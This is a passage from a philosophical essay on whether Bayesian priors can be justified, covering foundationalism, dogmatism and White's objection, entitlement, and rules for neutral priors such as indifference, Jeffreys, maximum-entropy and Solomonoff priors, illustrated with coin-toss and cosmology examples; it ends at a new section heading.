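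Lin acknowledges an old complaint about convergence, which borrows Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. A defender can reasonably reply that a method is already defective if it would fail even with unlimited data. But requiring convergence can only rule methods out, and it rules out few of the priors that scientists disagree about. The logarithmic and reference priors for neutrino masses would both lead to the correct ordering if the measurements became precise enough. Cosmologists choosing a measure over the initial conditions of the universe cannot expect many more observations on the largest scales. If two measures fit the existing observations equally well, requiring convergence will not help to choose between them.

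## Can foundationalism justify a prior?

When neither existing nor future data can decide between two priors, a foundationalist might hold that one of them is basic, meaning that it needs no support from any other belief. Most writing on foundationalism concerns beliefs about headaches, hands and tables, so it is not obvious that a prior could be basic.

The main argument for foundationalism starts from the regress of reasons and rules out the alternatives to basic beliefs. One alternative is to let the chain of reasons stop at unjustified beliefs. Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, objects that this would make justification far too easy. Someone over six feet tall who believes that aliens have abducted everyone of that height can validly infer that they have been abducted too, but the inference doesn't justify the conclusion because there is no reason to believe the premise. Foundationalists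 argue that endless and circular chains also fail to justify beliefs, which leaves only basic beliefs.

Even if this is right, it shows only that some beliefs are basic if any are justified, not which ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher James Pryor thinks that examples make a better case. The beliefs that one has a headache and that black is not white do not seem to depend on anything else. A prior over a coin's bias is a less clear example.

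### What makes a belief basic

Classical foundationalists want basic beliefs that cannot be wrong. Descartes's belief that he exists is the standard example, since nobody can falsely believe that they exist. But a belief that cannot be false may still be unjustified. If someone merely guesses that a complicated mathematical theorem is true, their belief could not have been false, but they have no justification for it. Many classical foundationalists therefore require the person's grounds for the belief to guarantee its truth. On one version, a person in pain is directly aware of the pain, and could not have that awareness without being in pain. This leaves very few basic beliefs, and it is hard to get from certainties about present sensations to justified beliefs about coins, let alone about the early universe.

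Modest foundationalists accept fallible basic beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* gives the example of a grandmother who looks at her hands and believes she has hands. A very good prosthesis could fool her, but she still seems fully justified. Michael Huemer's phenomenal conservatism explains why. On this view, if something seems true to a person, they have some justification for believing it unless they have a defeater, a reason to think the belief false or its source untrustworthy. Pryor's dogmatism makes a similar claim about perception. Someone who seems to see a coin land heads can justifiably believe that it did without first establishing that their eyesight is reliable.

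Both views are internalist, because they make justification depend only on what is in the person's mind. Externalists let it depend on other facts as well. According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is basic if it comes from a process that does not draw on other beliefs and that usually produces true ones. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no idea that he is one. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilism seems to imply that this belief is justified, but most people think it is not. The opposite problem arises if a demon deceives someone by giving them exactly our experiences. Nearly all of that person's beliefs are false, so reliabilism seems to imply that they are unjustified, yet they seem as justified as ours.

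### Objections to basic beliefs

Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience can be a foundation, and BonJour later turned the attack into a dilemma. Suppose someone sees a coin land heads. If the experience represents the coin as showing heads, it could be wrong, so it seems to need justification, as a belief does. If it represents nothing, as with an unfamiliar smell, it is hard to see how the experience could be a reason to believe anything in particular.

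Huemer and Pryor reply that an experience can represent the world without needing justification. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal to someone who knows about the illusion, and nobody calls that person irrational for seeing them that way. This is a good reason to think that appearances are neither justified nor unjustified, but it does not explain how they justify beliefs. BonJour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, argued that nothing could explain this. A state can support a belief only because it presents something as true, and BonJour thought that anything that does this needs support itself.

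BonJour also had a more general objection. Suppose that a feature F makes a belief basic. F is a reason to accept the belief only if beliefs with F are likely to be true. BonJour concluded that whoever holds the belief must be justified in thinking both that it has F and that such beliefs are likely to be true. When the belief is about the world, experience has to support at least one of those claims. The supposedly basic belief then depends on another belief about the world, so it is not basic.

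Externalists answer that the two claims need only be true. BonJour thought that this makes the believer like an accurate thermometer. An observer who knows that the thermometer is accurate can rely on it, but the believer has no reason for the belief. Another reply is that the objection applies equally to coherence theories. If F is replaced by "coheres with the person's other beliefs", the same reasoning requires a further justification for thinking that coherent beliefs are likely to be true. BonJour used the objection to support a coherence theory, but he later became a foundationalist.

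Critics also say that basic beliefs are arbitrary, because the person accepts them for no reason. William Alston replied that being justified is different from being able to show it. The grandmother may have no answer to a sceptic who asks how she knows her hands are real, but she can still be justified in believing that they are. This reply is persuasive about hands, but it is less helpful when two scientists disagree about a prior, since each is asking the other to show that the prior is reasonable.

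### Evidence and Jeffrey's rule

Conditionalization treats evidence much as a classical foundationalist treats basic beliefs. Someone who learns D gives it a credence of 1, and no later conditionalization on something they had thought possible can lower it. If they then find out that the person recording the coin tosses was drunk, they cannot become less sure of the record.

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that allows uncertain evidence. If an experience changes someone's credence in E, but not to 0 or 1, the new credence in a hypothesis H should be

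$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P_{\text{old}}(H\mid E)\,P_{\text{new}}(E)+P_{\text{old}}(H\mid \neg E)\,P_{\text{new}}(\neg E)$$

Suppose someone begins with equal credences in the fair-coin model and the bias model with the uniform prior over θ. They see the first 19 tosses clearly, and 13 are heads. They only glimpse the last toss, and end up with a credence of 0.8 that it was heads. Their credence in bias should be 0.56 given that the last toss was heads, and 0.39 given that it was tails. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives a credence in bias of 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.53.

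Jeffrey's rule bears on a dispute between classical and modest foundationalists. C. I. Lewis argued that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Timothy McGrew argued similarly that if the probability of rain is 0.9, that figure must come from some further information, so a merely probable belief cannot be a foundation. Mark Pastin replied to Lewis that some statements can have a probability that doesn't come from other statements. In the coin example, Lewis would derive the 0.8 from a certainty about how the last toss looked, while Pastin could start from the 0.8. Jeffrey's rule shows that starting from the 0.8 is at least mathematically consistent.

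However, Jeffrey's rule does not determine whether 0.8 was the right response to the glimpse. It also takes the figures 0.56 and 0.39 from the existing credences, which depend on the prior. Even a complete foundationalist explanation of how seeing a coin justifies beliefs about tosses would not explain why anyone should spread credence evenly over θ.

### Where a prior could get its justification

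Earlier data can justify a prior for later data, but a prior held before any data is neither an experience nor a conclusion from experience. It might be basic a priori, meaning that reflection alone justifies it. It might be justified by default, so that a person may rely on it until they find a reason not to. Or it might have no justification. Anyone who relies on it must then either accept the subjective Bayesian's view that it needs none or admit that their conclusions are no better supported than the alien abduction.

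BonJour objected to foundations only for beliefs about the world, and allowed that a priori knowledge might have to rest on them. His objection may therefore not apply to the claim that it is reasonable to spread credence evenly over θ, because that claim is about reasoning rather than about a coin.

But BonJour's underlying demand, that a standard of justification should tend to lead to the truth, is hard for an a priori prior to meet. A prior is not true or false, so the nearest equivalent is that its probabilities should roughly match how often things happen. With the uniform prior, the probability of getting between 7 and 13 heads in 20 tosses is one third. For coins from a mint where the chances of heads cluster around ½ with a standard deviation of 0.05, it happens about 85 per cent of the time, and nobody could tell by reflection whether their coin came from such a mint.

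A defender can reply that the uniform prior is meant to be reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about the mint. That is plausible, but it gives up the link to truth that BonJour wanted. The defender must also say which prior expresses ignorance, and there are competing rules for that.

BonJour mentions another possible source of a priori support. On a theory of probability like Rudolf Carnap's, a general claim about the world could be more probable than not because it is true in most of the ways the world could be. BonJour objects that this would not allow anyone to assert the claim outright. A Bayesian can accept that, because they need only a credence. In this respect it is easier to find a foundation for credences than for beliefs. But the Bayesian still has to justify a way of counting the possibilities, which is very close to justifying a prior.

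The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a similar problem for classical foundationalists. If a person must be justified in believing that their evidence makes a conclusion probable, some beliefs about probability must be justified without inference. The entry calls this idea unpopular but not absurd.

### White's argument against dogmatism

White (2006) argued in *Problems for Dogmatism* that the appearance of hands justifies believing that one has hands only if one also has independent justification for rejecting sceptical alternatives, such as being a handless brain in a vat that receives experiences of hands. If so, a dogmatist cannot appeal to experience alone to avoid the question of what justifies a prior.

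In *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, McBride (2017) works through a simpler case. A table is equally likely to be red or white. The light is red with probability one third and white with probability two thirds, independently of the table's color. A red table looks red in either light, and a white one looks red only in red light. When someone sees that the table looks red, their credences should change as follows.

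| Possibility | Before looking | After the table looks red |
|---|---|---|
| Red table, red light | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Red table, white light | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| White table, red light | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| White table, white light | 0.33 | 0 |

When the person looks at the table, their credence that it is red rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but their credence that it is *not* a white table in red light falls from 0.83 to 0.75. The sceptical possibility has become more likely because a white table in red light would look exactly as this table did.

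This holds in general. Let p be what the person ends up believing, E the experience, and S a sceptical hypothesis that entails E and denies p. Because S entails E,

$$P(S\mid E)=\frac{P(S)}{P(E)}\ge P(S)$$

Learning E therefore cannot lower the credence in S. And because p and S cannot both be true, the credence in p can never be higher than the credence that S is false:

$$P(p\mid E)\le P(\neg S\mid E)\le P(\neg S)$$

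Someone who looks at a table and becomes 95 per cent confident that it is red must already have been at least 95 per cent confident that it was not a white table in red light. If experience alone had justified the belief that the table is red, the person could apparently have started with no view about the lighting.

That limit is often too high, because the credence in S after the experience is P(S) divided by P(E), and E may be very improbable. For example, the person who doubted that the 20 coin tosses were predetermined gave a credence of about one in a billion to the hypothesis that this particular sequence was predetermined. White's limit therefore allows almost complete confidence that the hypothesis is false, but the tosses raise its credence to about one in a thousand. The credence is still that low only because the person initially thought predetermination unlikely.

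Weatherson (2014) proves a closely related result about induction in *Probability and Scepticism*. Let E be the claim that the first toss of a coin is heads, and H the claim that the second is heads. With a uniform prior over θ, the coin's chance of heads, the claim "either E is false or H is true" has a probability of 5/6 before any tosses. If the first toss is heads, the probability of H rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability of the either-or claim falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The first toss therefore supports H but not the link between E and H, which was already in the person's prior.

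Weatherson concludes that anyone who wants to avoid scepticism must either accept a priori knowledge of contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise) or deny that people should always update by conditionalizing. His earlier *Scepticism, Rationalism, and Externalism* (2006) gave the options as scepticism about induction, substantial a priori knowledge of contingent facts, and a strongly externalist theory of knowledge.

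The a priori option is less extravagant than it sounds, because every Bayesian starts with credences about contingent matters, including those who start at one half. Bayesians still face the awkward question of whether anything makes their starting credences better than others, and White's argument makes it hard to avoid that question by appealing to experience.

### How dogmatists reply

Pryor's best-known reply is that the inference from "this table is red" to "this is not a white table in red light" can justify its conclusion for someone who has no doubts about the lighting, even though it won't persuade anyone who already has them. The distinction between justifying and persuading is useful, but it doesn't answer White by itself, because in the table example a person's credence in the conclusion falls even if nobody is trying to persuade them.

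A dogmatist can accept White's calculation and deny that it matters. Nicholas Silins has argued that justification for rejecting a sceptical hypothesis might be necessary for a perceptual belief to be justified, without being what justifies it. Similarly, a match needs oxygen to light, but striking it is what lights it. Silins's distinction may save the claim that perception justifies beliefs directly, but it still requires the favourable prior, so it doesn't help a Bayesian who has to defend that prior.

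In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller rejects the calculation's assumption that someone who sees a red table should update only on "the table looks red". No Bayesian rule requires this, because conditionalization applies only after an experience has changed some credence. Miller thinks a dogmatist should let the experience directly change the credence in "the table is red" as well. If that credence rises to 0.95, the credence in a white table under red light can be at most 0.05, even though it was 0.17 before, so White's limit no longer applies.

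Miller combines this proposal with Jeffrey's rule. If a person had to become certain that the table is red, they could not easily change their mind on learning that the lights were red. Jeffrey's rule lets them raise their credence to only 0.95 and lower it later.

The proposal is consistent, but it does not explain why the credence should rise to 0.95 rather than 0.75. The course handout *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) describes an example from White that illustrates the problem. While Jack sleeps, experimenters draw one of three cards at random. One tells them to replace his hands with fakes, another to leave him alone, and the third to remove his hands and leave stumps. When he wakes and sees what look like hands, he should be only 50 per cent confident that they are real, so it would be absurd for the experience to raise his credence straight to 0.95.

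Miller can agree, because he allows Jack's background beliefs to limit how far an experience should move him. He says this happens outside the formal model. David Christensen has objected that leaving such matters outside the model makes Bayesianism much less explanatory. The objection seems fair. Jack should stop at 0.5 because he knows the chances of the three cards, and a prior is the normal way to represent that knowledge.

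Luca Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* replies that an experience and a belief about that experience can support different things, so nothing about the experience follows from White's calculation, which uses the belief. Miller objects that every Bayesian update has to start from a proposition, and that White's mistake was choosing the wrong one.

Weatherson suspects the best response is to give up the rule that people should always conditionalize. The rule implies that a rational person has settled in advance what every possible piece of evidence would support, and then only has to collect evidence. Weatherson finds this implausible, because people sometimes cannot tell what evidence supports until they have it.

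That is a sensible description of much scientific work, but it is dangerous in model comparison. Someone who counts 14 heads and only then decides what 14 heads would support may have learned something about the evidence, or may have done what a person with a fitted prior does. To tell which, we need to know what they would have decided after 6 heads, and we can no longer work that out by conditionalization.

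All these replies concern beliefs that experience might justify directly, such as the belief that a table is red or that a toss landed heads. Nobody sees that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads, or that a measure over initial conditions is the right one. Dogmatism could therefore be correct about perception and still leave the choice of prior unjustified.

### Entitlement and default priors

Crispin Wright proposed a different kind of foundation, entitlement, in 2004. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) describes it as a rational warrant that does not come from evidence. Roughly, a person may take something for granted in an inquiry if they have no sufficient reason to doubt it and could defend it only by relying on assumptions that are no more secure. Wright treats entitlement as a rival to dogmatism, and it would be unnecessary if dogmatism could answer the sceptic in general.

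Entitlement fits White's result well. If confidence that the table is red requires prior confidence that the lighting is normal, perhaps people are entitled to that prior confidence without having checked the lighting. A foundationalist could then admit that no evidence supports the prior but still deny that it is merely a hunch.

Entitlement is most convincing for assumptions that nearly every inquiry needs, such as that memory is not wholly unreliable, but a Bayesian needs a specific prior. In McBride's example, priors of 2/3, 0.95 and 0.99 for white light lead to credences of 0.75, 0.95 and 0.99, respectively, that the table is red. Being entitled to trust the lighting does not determine which of these priors to use.

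Rival priors are a more serious difficulty. One person assumes that any bias in a coin favours heads, and another assumes that it favours tails. Neither has any evidence against their assumption, and neither can justify it without relying on other assumptions about coins. If that is enough for entitlement, both are entitled, and the same 14 heads are evidence of bias for one and of fairness for the other. If it isn't enough, Wright's theory needs a further condition that separates good assumptions from bad ones, and anyone defending a prior would have to show that it meets that condition.

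Philosophers have raised a similar objection to the view that simply having a belief gives a person some justification for it. Someone might believe, without any evidence, that the number of grains of sand on a beach is even. They have no reason to think it is odd, yet the belief hardly seems justified. A cosmologist who assumes that pocket universes count in proportion to their volume, and whose only reason is the lack of objections, may be in much the same position.

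A more cautious default would avoid taking sides, for instance by giving "even" and "odd" a credence of one half each. This looks much better, but it is unclear what such a credence means. *On having no reason*, a reply to White's argument, uses the example of an unfamiliar card game. At first, a player spreads credence evenly over the outcomes out of ignorance. The player then learns the rules and finds that the odds require exactly the same credences. The player has gained a reason for these credences without changing them.

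A Bayesian can capture part of this difference. A uniform prior over θ and the prior learned from other coins at the mint both give a probability of one half that the first toss lands heads. The prior learned from other coins changes much less after 14 heads in 20 tosses, because it reflects more information. But someone with no such information could adopt the same prior on a whim, and the calculation would be exactly the same. So we can tell from the shape of a prior how much information a person is acting as if they had, but not whether they have it.

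### Is a basic prior still arbitrary?

To call a prior basic is to claim that it can be justified without a reason. This kind of claim is convincing for some beliefs because the critic has no serious alternative to offer. Almost nobody thinks that black might be white or that their headache might really be an itch. But there usually are serious alternatives to a prior, which is why critics call priors arbitrary.

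In the dispute over neutrino masses, each side could have declared its own starting point basic, but this would neither have strengthened its argument nor helped readers choose between the two. Both sides instead gave reasons, which can be criticised, though they may not settle the matter.

Phenomenal conservatives might say that a prior is justified if it seems reasonable on reflection, since they think intellectual impressions, such as the impression that 2 + 3 = 5, can provide justification just as perceptual ones can. But if a uniform prior over θ seems right to one person and a uniform prior over the odds seems right to another, each has some justification by this standard. Once they learn of the disagreement, it would be reasonable for both to become less confident in their impressions, but phenomenal conservatism alone does not identify a prior that they should then share.

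Given Alston's distinction, one of them could be justified without being able to show it. Perhaps there is a best prior for someone who knows nothing about a coin, and one person has grasped it. This is coherent, and Sahlén's brief remarks do not rule it out. But it would be of little use in cosmology, where someone who relied on the wrong measure might feel as confident as someone who relied on the right one.

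### Does a foundation avoid circularity?

Foundationalism answers the charge of circularity better. If someone would have used the same prior whatever the data turned out to be, none of the support it produces comes from fitting the prior to the data. This is true of any basic prior that stays fixed, even an arbitrary one, so Sahlén's complaints of arbitrariness and self-confirmation need separate answers.

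However, the prior escapes circularity because it stays fixed, not because it is basic. Norton's Bayesian preferred one value of a constant to another for no reason and fixed that preference in advance, so the resulting confidence was arbitrary but not circular.

The data can also influence what seems basic. Critics of phenomenal conservatism describe a case in which Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes him look angry to her. Many philosophers doubt that the way he looks to her can justify her belief that he is angry. Huemer is more willing to say that it can, provided she has no reason to suspect the influence of her fear. Similarly, someone who has seen 14 heads in 20 tosses may find a prior that favours heads more natural without realising that the tosses are the reason. If such an impression is enough to make a prior basic, a basic prior can still have been fitted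 to the data.

Modest foundationalism creates a further risk because it allows people to give up a basic belief when evidence counts against it. This is sensible for beliefs about tables, but whether it is sensible for priors depends on how the person makes the change. Suppose someone treats it as basic that any bias favours heads, but plans to switch to a prior that favours tails if fewer than half of the tosses are heads. They will always end up with whichever prior fits the tosses better, so they are fitting the prior to the data.

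The person can avoid this by deciding beforehand how much weight each prior deserves. Giving half to each produces the uniform prior. The prior that favours heads can still lose credibility if the tosses come up mostly tails, but it no longer gets full credit if they come up mostly heads. Ijjas and colleagues accuse cosmologists of instead changing the measure when weighting by volume failed. If the accusation is accurate, it makes no difference how natural the original measure seemed, because a foundation protects against circular confirmation only if the person is prepared to let the theory lose support when the foundation fails.

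## Do rules for neutral priors supply a foundation?

Objective Bayesians choose priors by a rule. The rule uses the list of possibilities, and sometimes the design of the experiment, but never the result, so the prior cannot be fitted to the data. If reflection alone could justify such a rule, the rule would be a foundation for every prior that follows from it, and those priors would need no separate defense.

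### The principle of indifference

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in possibilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. For a die that looks symmetrical, it gives each face a probability of 1/6. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer argues that the principle is close to being true by definition. If a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a claim, then a person with more reason to believe A than B has a reason to favour A. A person with no reason to favour either must therefore have equal reason to believe each. The argument assumes only that amounts of reason can be compared.

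The principle has even led to correct predictions. *Indifference* (van Fraassen 1989) discusses a problem posed by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, in which someone drops a needle on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If all angles and all distances from the nearest line are equally probable, the needle touches a line with probability 1/π, or about 0.32, and experiments agree closely. But if, instead of the angle, one spreads credence evenly over the distance between the needle's two ends, measured at right angles to the lines, the probability is 1/4.

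Van Fraassen's simplest example is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges up to 2 cm long. What is the probability that a cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm? An even spread over edge length gives 1/2. A cube with a 1 cm edge has a face area of 1 cm², and the maximum is 4 cm², so an even spread over area gives 1/4. Its volume is 1 cm³, and the maximum is 8 cm³, so an even spread over volume gives 1/8. All three calculations are about the same cubes, and someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no obvious reason to prefer one of them.

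The same difficulty arises with the coin. If someone spreads credence evenly over all 1,048,576 sequences of 20 tosses, each sequence gets the probability that the fair-coin model gives it. However many heads come up, the credence that the next toss will be heads stays at one half. Spreading credence evenly over the 21 possible numbers of heads is equivalent to the uniform prior over θ, which gives the next toss a 0.68 probability of heads after 14 heads in 20. Rudolf Carnap recommended a method of this second kind because it allows learning from experience. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, points out that neutrality between sequences prevents such learning, so neutrality cannot be all we want from a prior.

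According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White defends the principle by arguing that the fault lies in the judgements people apply it to. The evidence cannot be neutral both between equal ranges of length and between equal ranges of area, so at least one of those judgements must be wrong. This may save the principle from contradiction, but it does not show which judgement to give up.

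### Symmetry and explanation

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, looked for the answer in what a problem leaves unspecified. In his main example, someone tosses a long straw onto a circle. If the straw crosses the circle, what is the probability that the chord it marks is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle? Joseph Bertrand had shown that the probability is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is evenly spread, 1/3 if the angles at which it meets the circle are evenly spread, and 1/4 if its midpoint is evenly spread over the circle's area.

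Jaynes noticed that Bertrand had specified neither the size of the circle nor its exact position. If the problem has a definite answer, slightly enlarging or moving the circle should not change it. Changing its size rules out 1/3, because straws that met one circle at evenly spread angles would not meet a smaller circle inside it that way. Changing its position also rules out 1/4, which leaves 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with those predicted.

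Jaynes explained the agreement by the throwers' lack of skill. People who can barely hit the circle cannot produce a different pattern on a circle slightly to the left. This explanation is convincing, but it relies on knowledge of how people throw straws. If they chose the chord by spinning a pointer twice to mark two points on the rim, the answer would be 1/3. Jaynes accepted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution.

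The method also seems to solve a version of the cube problem. If the unit of length does not matter, ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, such as 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 4 cm, should get the same probability. For cubes with edges between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is at most 2 cm is then log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. Calculating with area or volume gives the same result.

However, van Fraassen reports a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Milne. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The same logarithmic rule gives a probability of 0.27 that at least half the liquid is water when applied to the proportion of water, but 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Jaynes admitted that this problem has more symmetries than any one prior can satisfy.

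Norton (2006) shows in *Ignorance and Indifference* that enough ignorance always has this effect. If someone knows only that x is between 0 and 1, they could just as well describe it by 1 − x, so x should be as likely to fall below 0.2 as above 0.8. They could also describe it by 1 − √(2x − x²). Like 1 − x, this formula gives back x when applied twice, so neither description seems more basic than the other. It turns 0.2 into 0.4, so x should also be as likely to fall below 0.2 as above 0.4. Falling above 0.4 is then no more likely than falling above 0.8, so values between 0.4 and 0.8 have zero probability. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 gives the rest of the range zero probability too.

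An objectivist can reply that nobody would describe a quantity by such a contrived formula. This is reasonable, but anyone who knows which descriptions are natural already knows something about the quantity. In *Probability and Symmetry*, Bartha and Johns (2022) defend the more modest claim that people are justified in treating certain outcomes as equally probable relative to a given class of symmetries. The choice of that class still needs a justification.

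Huemer proposes that people should spread credence evenly over the possibilities that come first in the order of explanation, where causes come before effects, earlier states before later ones, and parts before wholes. In one example, Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. An even spread over the duration gives a probability of 1/2 that the trip took less than an hour and a half, while an even spread over her average speed gives 2/3. Her speed explains how long the trip took, so on Huemer's proposal the probability is 2/3. Similarly, a coin's chance of heads, θ, helps explain the sequence of tosses, which is a reason to spread credence evenly over values of θ instead of over sequences.

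This is the best of these replies, because it gives a reason, independent of the result, for preferring one description. But applying it requires knowing which quantity explains the other. If the factory cuts cubes to length, edge length explains volume, but if it pours measured amounts of iron into moulds, volume explains edge length. Something also explains the coin's chance of heads, perhaps the position of its centre of mass, and an even spread over positions need not give an even spread over θ. In cosmology, Huemer's rule seems to favour applying the size limit before inflation, as Carroll and Tam did, because earlier states explain later ones. But someone must still choose how to count those earlier states, and the rule cannot guide that choice if nobody knows what explains them.

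### Jeffreys priors and reference priors

Harold Jeffreys found a rule that gives the same answer whichever parameter a statistician uses. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how well the planned experiment can distinguish θ from nearby values. If the statistician switches from θ to another parameter φ, the information changes by exactly the amount needed to keep the probabilities the same:

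$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)}\,d\varphi=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

For the coin, each toss carries information 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the Jeffreys prior is

$$p(\theta)=\frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}$$

This prior is highest near 0 and 1. It assigns a probability of 0.41 to chances of heads below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 0.20 under the uniform prior. Those extreme values make 14 heads in 20 very improbable, so the Bayes factor for bias falls from 1.29 to 0.91. Neither figure is strong evidence, but they favour opposite models, even though both priors come from rules meant to be neutral. The estimated chance of heads is almost the same, at 0.68 under the uniform prior and 0.69 under this one.

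The Jeffreys prior is the same whichever parameter is used, but it depends on the experiment. For the cubes, it is undefined until someone decides how to measure them. If a ruler's typical error is the same for every cube, the Jeffreys prior is uniform over length. If the error is a fixed percentage of the length, the prior is uniform over the logarithm of length. It would be strange if changing the ruler changed what people should believe about a factory they know nothing about.

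Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo developed, generalise this approach. A reference prior is chosen so that the data add as much information as possible to what it already contains. For a single parameter in a well-behaved model, it is normally the Jeffreys prior. With several parameters, it can depend on which one the statistician most wants to learn about.

*Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism* (Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, 2010) describes the objection that reference priors depend on results the experiment could have produced but did not. Suppose the experimenter had planned to stop at the sixth tail instead of after 20 tosses, and the same sequence had come up. The likelihood would be the same, but the Jeffreys prior would be proportional to 1/[(1 − θ)√θ], which favours high chances of heads.

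Bernardo replies that scientists can use a reference prior to work out what they could conclude if they began with very little information compared with what the experiment could provide. That makes it a useful standard for comparing analyses. But if the prior depends on the plan for tossing the coin, it cannot simply describe what an ignorant person should believe about the coin, so it is less suitable as a foundation.

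### Priors with no finite total

The Jeffreys prior for the plan that stops at the sixth tail is also defective because its total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Improper priors often come from symmetry arguments. For example, Jaynes argued that a prior for an unknown time t should have the same form in minutes as in seconds. Only a prior proportional to 1/t has this property, and its total over all positive times is infinite. Norton objects that people using minutes and people using seconds are not in exactly the same position, because both know whose numbers will be 60 times larger. He grants that this may not matter.

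No constant can scale an improper prior so that it totals 1, so its scale is arbitrary. This often causes no trouble in estimation, because multiplying a prior by a constant does not change the posterior. But multiplying a parameter's prior by a constant multiplies the Bayes factor for a model with that parameter against one without it by the same constant, so the Bayes factor can take any positive value.

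For instance, someone might spread credence evenly over the logarithm of the coin's odds, θ/(1 − θ), which run from zero to infinity. Averaging over this prior gives a Bayes factor of 6.44 times an unknown constant. Cutting off the range gives a definite number. The Bayes factor for bias is 1.39 if the odds run from 1:10 to 10:1, 0.47 if they run from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1, and 0.23 if they run from 1:1,000,000 to 1,000,000:1. The estimated chance of heads stays very close to 0.70 throughout.

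The constant cancels if both models contain the same parameter with the same improper prior. A statistician can also avoid the problem by using a partial Bayes factor, though that requires choosing a training sample. If the training sample is one head and one tail, it turns the even spread over log odds into the uniform prior over θ, and the other 18 tosses then give a Bayes factor of 1.61.

### Maximum entropy and short descriptions

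Sometimes people know a few facts and want to be neutral about everything else. Jaynes recommended choosing, from the distributions consistent with those facts, the one with the greatest entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If someone knows only that a die's average score is 4.5, instead of the usual 3.5, maximising entropy gives probabilities that rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six. But if the facts allow equal probabilities, those always have the greatest entropy, so the rule agrees with the principle of indifference and depends in the same way on how someone divides up the possibilities. Eagle adds that there may be no single best distribution. If someone knows only that a coin's probabilities of heads and tails differ by at least 0.2, a 0.6 probability of heads and a 0.4 probability of heads both give the greatest possible entropy.

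The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule that favours order. Suppose nine tosses come up tails, heads, tails, heads and so on, ending in tails. The uniform prior over θ gives heads on the next toss a probability of only 5/11, because it takes account of the number of heads but not the pattern. Solomonoff's rule gives a sequence σ a higher prior when a short computer program can produce it. If C(σ) is the length in bits of the shortest such program, then

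$$P(\sigma)\approx2^{-C(\sigma)}$$

A 20-toss sequence that a 10-bit program can generate gets a probability of about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times its probability under a fair coin.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Solomonoff and the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov showed that some languages are universal, meaning that their shortest program for any sequence is longer than another language's by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters for very long sequences, but for 20 tosses it can determine the result. Someone could modify a universal language so that the one-bit program "0" prints the exact sequence with 14 heads, and put an extra "1" in front of every other program. The new language would still be universal, but it would give that sequence a probability of at least one half, more than 500,000 times what a fair coin gives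 it. Choosing this language after the tosses would obviously be fitting, and choosing it beforehand would still be arbitrary.

Eagle raises a similar problem even for the ordinary words of familiar languages. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, suppose that something is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2031, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All green" and "all grue" are equally simple patterns in these data, but they lead to different predictions for emeralds first examined in 2031. Preferring the prediction of green requires a judgement about which words describe real similarities. A further, practical obstacle is that no program can compute C(σ) for every sequence.

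The same freedom affects model priors. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan describe three formulas that favour simple equations when fitting a curve to data. With 100 data points, the formulas set the prior odds of a straight line over a quadratic curve at 2 to 1, 2.7 to 1 and 10 to 1. All three rank the equations in the same order, but simplicity does not determine how large the preference should be.

### Can a probability express ignorance?

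Norton thinks these difficulties all arise because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Suppose someone has no idea whether a book's cover is red, blue or black. Indifference between the three colours gives each a probability of 1/3. But the person is just as ignorant about whether the cover is red or not red, which suggests 1/2 for red. If ignorance means having the same attitude to every claim that might be true or false, then "red", "blue" and "blue or black" should all have the same value. Additivity does not allow this, because the probability of "blue or black" must be the sum of the probabilities of "blue" and "black".

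A probability of zero cannot represent ignorance either, because the probabilities of the three colours must add up to 1 and conditionalization can never raise a probability of zero. In *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Norton argues that a prior also cannot be neutral about what to learn from experience, since for someone who conditionalizes, it settles in advance how to respond to every later piece of evidence.

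Norton's argument refutes the claim that a prior can represent complete ignorance. But few scientists are completely ignorant. Someone who models a coin as having a fixed chance of heads already assumes that the order of the tosses does not matter, and so has a reason to treat sequences with the same number of heads alike. The rules work best when people can recognise a symmetry but have no reason to prefer one side of it. Norton welcomes the term "reference prior" because, unlike "ignorance prior", it is not an overstatement.

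### Is coherence enough?

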